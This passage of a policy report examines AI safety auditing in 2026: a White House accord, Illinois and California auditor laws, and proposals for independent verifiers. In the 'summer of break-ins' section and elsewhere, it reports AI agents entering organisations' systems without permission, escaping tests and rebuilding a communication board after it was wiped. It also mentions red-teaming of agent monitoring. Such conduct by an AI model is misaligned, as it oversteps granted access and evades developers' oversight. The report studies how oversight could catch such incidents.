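- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer goes further than the June executive order in that its controls should already be running during training, so they could catch problems in a model that never leaves the company.

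The design closely resembles the way American companies check their accounts. Managers run the financial controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits the results, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. But that system is also backed by law. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, auditors may not sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and a separate board inspects the audit firms. The accord has the same layers inside the company but none of these legal requirements. Accountants also have detailed rules on what counts as revenue, while there is no agreed way to measure a model's alignment.

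The auditor also checks only whether a company's controls work as intended. If a company designs a filter to block 90 percent of dangerous requests, the auditor confirms that it blocks 90 percent. The company alone decides whether the other 10 percent is acceptable, and the auditor has no say over whether to release the model.

### A summer of break-ins

The wording about hacking follows the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) takes these details from a brief by a scientific panel set up by the UN. It adds that Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and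 found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. Meta also reported an incident.

The two months between the first traffic and the July audit are a good argument for the accord's second layer. OpenAI's engineers had seen the warning signs, but they needed someone whose job was to follow up on them.

The White House also had political reasons to act. Communities across the country were fighting new data centres, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes the backlash as a political challenge for Republicans. On the day of the signing, senators blocked a bill to make safety reviews mandatory, and Trump promised neither to limit AI development nor to support calls for "guardrails". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"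 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

This looks a lot like an unwilling government delegating to appear active. Trump instead said that the government is unable to do the job. He told reporters it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He is partly right, since few officials could judge a frontier model's controls. But CAISSI already tests such models, and the government could at least have asked for the auditors' reports.

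### The promises of 2023

Five of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all but xAI, had already made similar promises to the Biden White House. In July 2023, seven developers made eight voluntary commitments, which included testing models internally and externally before release and protecting their weights from theft. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but did not sign the 2026 accord.

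*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found very uneven results. OpenAI earned 83 percent of the available points, but the average across the 16 companies was just over half. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may have had good security that they didn't disclose, but outsiders get little reassurance from a promise if they can't see whether it has been kept.

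The 2023 commitments also began to turn into law. That October, Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. This is a discouraging precedent for the accord's last part, which reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." If a president codifies them by executive order, the next president could revoke it just as quickly.

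### The Super Intelligence Force sets dates

At the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, along with a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. From 2017 to 2020 Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices company accounts, so he knows the system that the accord resembles.

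The task force has three vice chairs. Emil Michael became the Pentagon's technology chief in 2025, and the Pentagon has spent much of 2026 in a legal fight with Anthropic. Scott Kupor used to work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Trump made Andrew Ferguson chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, in 2025. A company could reasonably worry that such a group would treat it too harshly, and the public could worry that the group would be too lenient with the industry as a whole.

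The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. The companies then met the task force and agreed to deadlines, which the White House published on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

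The order of these steps is a little odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the standards they will check. An auditor could help by pointing out gaps in a draft, but if it helps to write a standard, it will later be judging its own work. The board committee is supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, so it can see whether the company has written any but will have almost no evidence about whether staff follow them.

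Four weeks is also a short time to choose an auditor. Few organisations can examine a frontier developer, and a company that has to sign a contract by 31 December will probably choose one it already knows. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the audit takes a year.

Still, the dates are an improvement. In September an outsider could not tell whether a company was breaking the accord, because the company could always say it was working on complying. From 1 January, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company that cannot do so will have missed a date it agreed to.

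### Who writes the standards and who reads the reports

The task force set the dates but left the content of the standards to the companies. Under the accord, the companies also meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices for AI safety. The industry already has a body for such work, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, a few days after the first White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical papers on safety practices, and in 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

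The Forum is the obvious place to turn six sets of internal standards into one. A shared standard would make the audits much more useful, because if each company writes its own, an auditor can report only whether each company meets its own standard, and a company with low standards will pass most easily. But the companies would have to agree on a common text, and the least careful of them could weaken it by refusing to sign anything demanding. The Forum's members also pay for it, so it is badly placed to discipline one of them. Government staff could sit in on the drafting and publish their objections, which would take a handful of specialists and no new law.

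Most of what the accord produces will probably stay private. The auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The December list requires a company to announce its roadmap, but not to publish its standards, the auditor's findings or the problems it has fixed. Information that members share through the Forum also stays among them.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how an agent escaped from a test could help someone repeat the attack, and an auditor may see training methods that competitors would want to copy. But a company could publish a short summary of how long the auditor spent, what it could see, how many serious problems it found and how many remain. The Bangladesh Accord published its inspection reports even though it also dealt with commercial secrets.

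### The case for the accord

Speed is the best argument for the accord. The UN panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident on 21 September, the companies signed eight days later, and auditors should be in place about three months after that. Congress rarely passes a major law in three months, and an agency would then need more time to write the rules. If the next serious incident happens in spring 2027, a well-designed bill might still be waiting to pass, so an auditor may be more useful even if hired in haste.

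The accord's defenders also value its flexibility. Shri Narayanan, a professor of engineering at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that it balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. That report was less than two years old, so his point has some merit, but it supports a law that lets an agency update the rules rather than having no rules.

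Others regard the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain open. These two views are compatible for now but may diverge, because someone who wants self-regulation to work may hope the accord makes a law unnecessary.

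The accord could plausibly lead to legislation. Börzel noted that firms which already meet a high standard may lobby to make it compulsory, because that raises their competitors' costs. If the six companies spend heavily on audits in 2027 while Amazon, Microsoft and smaller developers spend nothing, the six will have a commercial reason to ask Congress for a law that covers everyone. This works only if the audits are expensive and thorough, because companies that pay little for an audit have no reason to complain about competitors who skip it.

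It is less clear how much the accord adds, since Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Earlier in September, Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman had promised the same for OpenAI. Both promises are more specific than the accord, which does not say how much an auditor may see, so the accord may matter more for the other four companies.

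### Independence without a definition

The accord calls for an "independent" auditor but does not define independence or specify what an auditor needs to know. It risks repeating the problems of Gujarat's old system, because the six companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, and it has no equivalent of the surprise back-checks.

Competence is just as uncertain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. The accord's current wording would allow an "audit" to be either six months of work by specialists who can read the company's internal messages or a week spent reading documents the company selected. Firms that sell AI audits have correctly pointed this out, though their complaints deserve some caution because they would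 gain business from a stricter definition.

A short definition could bar an auditor from earning more than a small share of its income from one developer, guarantee access to specified kinds of records, and require the board committee, not the managers, to hire and dismiss the auditor. With only six companies to audit, auditors would find the income limit hard to meet at first and would probably need outside funding to make up the difference.

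### Nobody to enforce it

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the danger.

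Only a weak threat of government action (a "shadow of hierarchy") backs the accord. The line about future laws suggests that legislation is possible, but Trump weakened that threat the same day by promising never to "stifle" the technology. The export controls in June were a much more serious threat, but they were not a penalty for breaking a promise, so they give companies little reason to take this accord seriously.

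Existing law may put some pressure on companies to keep their promises. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception. The vague wording would make such a case difficult, since a company could call almost any contractor an independent evaluator. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, although he later put its chairman on the task force.

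Private lawsuits could also make executives take audits seriously. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If an auditor told a company about a weak control and the company did nothing, the audit report would be powerful evidence for anyone the model later harmed. The risk of lawsuits could also lead company lawyers to ask for milder reports, which is one more reason to settle in advance what an auditor must write down.

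Critics also point out that some signers are among the president's donors. Musk spent more than $250 million in the 2024 election to help Trump and other Republicans. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a group that supports Trump, and Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to his inauguration. The donations do not prove that anyone bought lenient terms, and an administration that dislikes regulation might have offered the same terms without them. But the accord relies on moral pressure, and the president who would have to apply it owes some of the signers a good deal. Anthropic, by contrast, signed four days after an appeals court upheld the government's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, so it has reason to fear that officials would treat its failures more harshly than those of a friendlier company.

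### A contract in place of a promise

*Who Can Say No?*, published in October, starts with the authority the accord leaves out. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to make a difference. Those people must also answer for failing to act. By this definition, an auditor who can only report to a board has no control.

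They ask every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop that the organisation has used or tested. The December deadlines supply dates, but they include no named person who can halt a training run, no measurable result, and no way to stop.

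For the third question, the proposal is that each developer publish two "clocks", one for how long it takes to build a system and one for how long it takes to check it. If a company releases a major model every ten weeks and its auditor needs fifteen, the audit of one model arrives when its successor has already been on sale for five weeks. If the company speeds up to a release every five weeks, each audit arrives as the third successor comes out. Both numbers would be easy to publish, and together they would show whether the auditors were falling behind.

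Rosenbacke and colleagues arrange their proposals in three stages. First, a developer publishes its answers, which it can do alone and without revealing what its models can do. Next, a contract gives an outsider the power to order a stop. Finally, a law makes the arrangement last. They compare this with banking supervision, which began as an agreement among the banks and only later became binding through statute.

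The contract is the most interesting stage for a country whose legislature is deadlocked, because a court can enforce a contract without a new law. A developer depends on funders, insurers, cloud providers and customers, and each could make its business conditional on oversight by an outside supervisor. For instance, a bank that buys access to a model could reserve the right to cancel without a fee if the developer ignores an order to stop. A cloud provider could go further and suspend the computing power for a training run.

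But these parties may not want the job. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves argue that investors have bet on speed. They cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A cloud company that expects to earn tens of billions from a developer loses money whenever training stops. Google, which rents out computing power, also builds frontier models and owns part of Anthropic. The Bangladesh Accord worked as a contract partly because its signatories included trade unions, whose members would die if a factory collapsed. An AI contract would need a party with a similar interest in enforcing it. Large customers in banking or health care seem the best candidates, since an escaped agent could break into their systems and they have their own lawyers and money.

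Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge other limits, calling the proposal "a start, not a solution" and asking only for publication for now. A public record creates accountability only if it can lead to a consequence. A person with the authority to stop a system also needs the technical means to do it, and the summer's incidents suggest that developers do not always have them. Even a company that answers all three questions well can slow only its own work.

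They examined fifty older safeguards, from football referees to the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the safeguards people remember are mostly the ones that survived. To know whether small beginnings usually grow, we would also need to count the rules that a single company adopted and quietly dropped, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

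Publication would still take very little effort, and the roadmaps due on 31 December are a convenient place for it. Each company could state in its roadmap who can halt a training run and when someone last tested the halt.

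## Hired auditors and state-approved verifiers in US state law

Six companies promised at the White House to hire auditors. No law backs that promise, but an Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on 9 September that regulate auditors and let the state approve those with proven expertise, but don't require any developer to hire one.

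Illinois requires audits but does not vet the auditors, so a developer could comply by using an auditor that would fail California's vetting. California does not require audits.

### Who needs an auditor in Illinois

The Illinois act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only a "large frontier developer" has to hire an auditor, meaning a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The definition includes a small laboratory that belongs to a large company, but not an independent start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue.

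The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, whichever is later. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must have contributed to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

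### What the Illinois auditor checks

Each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of models the company uses only internally. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section of the act that imposes this duty, and assesses the controls and senior staff meant to make the framework work.

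That section also requires developers to publish a report with each new model and to send the state summaries of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor can therefore check more than whether a company follows its own framework. For example, an Illinois auditor can compare a summary with the test records behind it. California and New York also collect summaries about internal models, but have no independent way to check them.

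The developer still writes the framework. If a company sets a threshold that none of its models will ever reach, the auditor may have nothing to report beyond confirming that the company applied it correctly. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when no such law applied, and it could have done so in much the same way under this one.

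Auditors may see everything "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require them to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are sensible because thieves could steal the company's secrets from an auditor's laptop. But an auditor without copies or full notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the company later disputes.

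Under the act's independence rules, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't withhold payment for a report it dislikes, but it can hire someone else the following year. The same pressure corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat.

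### Who reads the report

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and recommend improvements. It also names the people who did the work and explains their methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may not see a first report until well into 2028 or later.

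Developers may redact material as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Officials will therefore struggle to tell whether a redacted page contains a training secret or an embarrassing failure. Having the auditor sign a statement that each redaction was justified would be a simple improvement.

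Even with redactions, Illinois will publish much more than the White House accord requires. An outside researcher could compare several companies' reports to see which auditors looked at internal models, how they tested them and how much the developers held back.

A developer that skips the audit, makes a misleading statement or violates its own framework faces a civil penalty. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. For a company that takes in $50 billion, it is 0.002 percent and probably much less than a delayed release would cost. Only the attorney general can sue under the act. A published report of a broken safeguard may threaten a developer more than the penalty does, because it would interest customers, investors and lawyers for anyone the model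 later harmed.

The act has no penalty for a careless or dishonest auditor. Illinois does not license auditors, so it cannot revoke a licence, and it has no second team to repeat part of the audit. If an auditor misses a serious danger, the developer can hire the same firm again.

Illinois found a good way to fund its own role under the act. From 1 January 2027, large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency each year and share the cost of administering the act. The agency could use that money to hire specialists who understand the reports. It will need them because an emergency agency has had little reason to employ people who can judge whether a test of a model was hard enough.

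The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) considers the Illinois act more exposed to a federal challenge than the California and New York transparency laws because of its audit requirement, though it is unsure whether the Trump administration will bring one. The federal government had not challenged either of the other two laws when the firm wrote in July.

### California's registry and its approved verifiers

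California's two laws create two kinds of status for auditors. Under the registration law (final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registration is not a mark of quality, and the agency must publish a notice that it does not endorse anyone on the registry.

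According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the same agency gives the more selective status, independent verification organisation (IVO), to auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. The agency must publish its criteria and procedures by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe their staff, benchmarks and methods, and how they manage conflicts of interest. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result.

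AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed than the other state's. An auditor may not review a system or control that it helped to build. A person may not work on an audit if they were substantially responsible for its subject at the company within the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not look for a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier version also banned them from accepting such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final text lets an auditor open negotiations the day after the work ends.

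Auditors must also describe what they could not check, including any gaps in the access they received. This rule is valuable because a clean result means little if the company kept the auditor away from its most capable model. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The public registry will show the auditor's name, methods and qualifications, but not the findings.

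California lets anyone report misconduct by auditors, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Under SB 813, the agency can withdraw an IVO's designation for reasons including conflicts of interest, weak cybersecurity and misleading audit reports.

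The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, between half and all of the federal testing centre's budget. The agency may charge auditors fees up to the reasonable cost of running the registry. If 20 auditors split a $5 million annual cost equally, each would pay $250,000 a year, enough to drive out a small non-profit. The registry covers ordinary business AI as well as frontier models, so there may be many more auditors and the fee may be much smaller.

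### The protection from lawsuits that disappeared

SB 813 originally offered developers a strong reason to use a verifier. In an early version, a company whose model had a certificate could use the certificate as a defence when sued for injury or property damage. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The final law includes neither provision. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit, so a court can consider the audit and still find the developer liable. It also states that no company has to use an IVO to develop or sell AI in California.

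The argument for legal protection is that it would bring companies into a voluntary scheme, because a developer that expects lawsuits might accept quite demanding tests in exchange for some certainty about what counts as reasonable care. The argument against it is that a person harmed by a certified model would bear the loss from the verifier's mistake. Protection would also make lenient verifiers more attractive, since their certificates would be as useful in court as a strict verifier's.

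California was probably right to remove the protection, because it had not yet decided what makes a verifier good enough. It could later add a limited version that applies, for example, only if the verifier had full access and the developer fixed every serious problem. For now, developers get little from the state for hiring an IVO, so demand will have to come from customers, Illinois or the White House accord.

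Other parts of the plan shrank as well. The early bill had private bodies certify that models were safe and withdraw the certificate from any that were not. The final definition of an audit covers a company's internal controls and processes, which is closer to what accountants do. Another version would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, but the legislature gave the work to an existing agency.

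The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, as the source of the bill. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement.

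### Regulators that compete with one another

The theory behind IVOs is called regulatory markets. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They doubt that governments can write detailed rules for AI or revise them fast enough, so they propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete on price and method.

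Suppose a government decides that AI agents must not break into outside computer systems more than once in every ten million tasks. One private regulator might require developers to run agents on isolated computers, and another might require a second AI system to watch every action. A developer would choose whichever method cost it less. The government would count the break-ins and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients exceeded the limit, so it would not need to know in advance which method was better.

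Private regulation lets officials supervise a few regulators instead of every technical decision at every company. The regulators can pay higher salaries than a civil service can, and they have a reason to invent cheaper tests. A method that works can spread without a new law.

California has adopted only part of this design. Hadfield and Clark would require developers to buy oversight, but SB 813 makes it voluntary. The bill's criteria cover the staff, methods and independence of an independent verification organization (IVO), but set no target for how safe its clients' models should be. If developers ignore California's IVOs, that will be weak evidence about whether a compulsory market would work.

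The government also has to be able to measure the outcome, which is harder. It can count break-ins if they happen fairly often and someone reports them, but catastrophes are too rare for this to work. Suppose a lax regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1 percent chance. The lax regulator still has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99^10), against about 99 percent for the strict regulator (0.999^10). After ten years without a catastrophe, the government would therefore have almost no evidence about which licence to withdraw.

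Governments would need smaller and more frequent signs of trouble, such as near misses. They could also test the regulators by hiding a known fault in a model and seeing which of them found it. Both approaches require technical staff, so a regulatory market reduces but does not eliminate a government's need for expertise. Börzel's warning about weak states applies here because a government that cannot judge its private regulators also cannot replace them.

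### The laxest verifier

Competition between verifiers may lower standards. If two verifiers have the same licence, but one usually finishes in three weeks with few objections while the other takes three months and often recommends a delay, most developers will be tempted by the first. The stricter verifier then loses clients or becomes more lenient. This can happen without dishonesty, because each verifier can believe that its own tests are sufficient.

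Reputation gives verifiers a reason to be strict, because a certificate from a verifier known to pass everyone is worth little to a bank deciding which model to buy. But this works only if the bank knows the verifier's record, and most customers will see only that the model has a state-approved certificate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

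In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors, which is a fair question even though her own firm sells AI audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. The government would have final approval over its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be separate from the civil service so that it could work as fast as the private sector. California's agency already has some of these powers, but it has no duty to inspect audits regularly and may learn of bad ones mostly through complaints.

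The same paper recommends standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between developers and audit firms. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Payment is probably the most important of these. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If developers paid into a common fund and that body assigned the auditors, auditors would no longer win more business from developers by being lenient. Illinois already collects money from large developers to run its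 act, so it could collect audit fees the same way, but its legislature would have to amend the law first.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much an auditor may need from the company it examines. METR's inquiry used about $400,000 in tokens, the units by which developers charge for model use. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the credits. This does not show that METR softened its findings. But a small non-profit would struggle to afford an inquiry on that scale alone, and an investigator should not have to ask the company under investigation for the means to continue. A common fund could pay for the credits as well as the auditor's fee.

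### What a frontier audit examines

Neither state specifies how deep an audit should go. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by a large group led by Miles Brundage of the research organisation AVERI, tries to fill that gap. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more demand for audits.

It defines a frontier audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or user data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. For each risk, they would verify the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The Illinois audit mostly lacks the comparison with best practice, so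 a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

The audit examines the whole company because testing one model can miss risks. A model may behave well in tests but still be easy to steal because too many employees can copy it, or the tested version may never reach customers. Auditors would look at computing hardware and management decisions as well as software. They might interview staff, read records of how the company approved a release, and check how it allocated its computing power, which could reveal a large, undisclosed training run.

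Four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence a reader should place in the result:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** requires more access to non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
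- **Levels 3 and 4** take progressively less on trust. At level 4 the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally possible yet.

Audits at different levels can reach the same favourable conclusion, so readers may trust a report too much if it doesn't state its level. For example, a developer might tell its auditor that it tested whether its strongest model could help with biological weapons and found little danger. At the lower levels, the auditor might examine the results and ask how the company ran the test. A more demanding audit would repeat part of the test and look for results that the company had left out. To rule out deception completely, the auditor would also have to establish that the company had no stronger model in its data centres.

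Illinois requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed, but not to state a level. Auditors could still add one in a single line, which would make their reports much easier to compare.

The paper also recommends that auditors choose their own measurements instead of confirming the company's. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. A finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption behind it stopped being true. For instance, an auditor who approved a model that could not browse the web would have to reassess it once the company gave it web access.

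For this reason, a yearly audit is not enough. The paper proposes combining periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident and automated monitoring of things that change daily. The Illinois law requires only the yearly audit.

There is some evidence that outside reviewers can find problems that developers then fix. METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026), and OpenAI afterwards widened the monitoring's coverage.

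### Why private auditors, and where to find them

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that publishing more information cannot replace auditors, because some details about a model have to stay secret and most readers could not interpret them. Companies should not audit themselves, and governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the checking. Private auditors can see confidential records and publish a conclusion that others can use, while public authorities approve the standards and punish auditors that fail to meet them.

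This argument supports using private auditors more strongly than it supports letting developers choose them, since a public body could assign the auditors. It also does not justify keeping full reports from the state. The paper itself envisages regulators receiving unredacted reports in some cases, which goes further than the Illinois act.

The immediate difficulty is a shortage of qualified auditors. The paper lists increasing their number quickly, without lowering quality, among its four most urgent challenges. A thorough audit needs expertise in testing models, safety research, computer security and corporate governance, and few organisations have all of these. The paper suggests that auditors form consortia or subcontract parts of the work. An accreditation programme could also certify specialists separately, so that a firm with excellent security staff could qualify for security work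 without expertise in biology.

Accounting firms are a source of extra capacity because they have thousands of staff who know how to trace a claim to a record, and they already follow professional rules on independence. Illinois accepts an auditor that contracts with outside safety experts instead of employing them. California lets licensed accountants follow their own professional standards instead of some of the state's rules for auditors. A large accounting firm could therefore enter the market quickly by hiring a few AI specialists. But it might do well at what accountants know, such as confirming that a manager signed a form, and badly at judging whether the test it documents was any good.

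The dates make the shortage worse, because developers will choose their first auditors before either state has a list of good ones. The accord's companies are supposed to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. The Illinois duty begins on 1 January 2028, which is also the deadline for California's IVO criteria, and the California registry may not open until a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. That would also give auditors some practice, and if the companies published the results, Illinois could learn what a competent audit looks like before it had to enforce the duty.

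### A study, a pilot and a federal draft

Virginia considered licensing verifiers but decided to study the idea first. As introduced, its bill would have let IVOs apply for a licence from the state's information technology agency, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *SB384* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* instead required a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether such a framework was feasible. The commission had to consider whether anyone can measure the risks of AI, what other states do and what a scheme would cost. If it favoured a framework, it also had to judge whether the technology agency could run the licensing. The law places no duty on developers or auditors.

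The Virginia General Assembly gave the commission $25,000 for this work (*Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). METR's inquiry into a single incident used 16 times that amount in tokens alone. A review of other states' laws costs little, but $25,000 won't pay for an experiment to test whether verifiers can measure risk.

Two weeks before the commission's deadline, a state watchdog found that the same technology agency was falling short in its oversight of AI. Mirshahi (2026), in *Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*, reports that the state had unclear rules and no guidance on assessing the risks. Such an agency could process licence applications, but it would struggle to tell good verifiers from those that only seem good.

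Connecticut chose a pilot for IVOs, as part of a broader AI law called SB 5. A pilot can provide evidence that a study cannot. For example, the state could have two verifiers assess the same system separately, then compare their findings to see how much the result depends on the verifier. But the pilot does not create a general duty for frontier developers to undergo audits. SB 5 does require them to protect employees who report dangers. An employee who knows what the company has hidden may help an auditor more than another week of reviewing documents would. According to Wilson Sonsini, the ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, and large developers must have anonymous reporting channels by 1 January 2027.

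The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft released by two members of Congress, one from each party. According to DLA Piper, it would require large frontier developers to retain IVOs for audits, and the federal government would license and oversee the IVOs. Illinois and California have kept these two elements separate. The draft is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's design than any of the state laws, because developers would have to hire auditors whose licences the government could withdraw. Congress would still have to introduce and pass a bill.

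Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal law instead of the state's own act if the state finds the federal requirements on risk assessment, incident reporting and audits at least substantially equivalent. A developer that broke the federal rules would then also be breaking Illinois law, so the state attorney general could act even if federal officials did not. If Congress overrode state law altogether, the attorney general would lose that power, and a federal office that licensed lax verifiers would weaken audits in every state.

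## European standards and the code of practice for general-purpose AI

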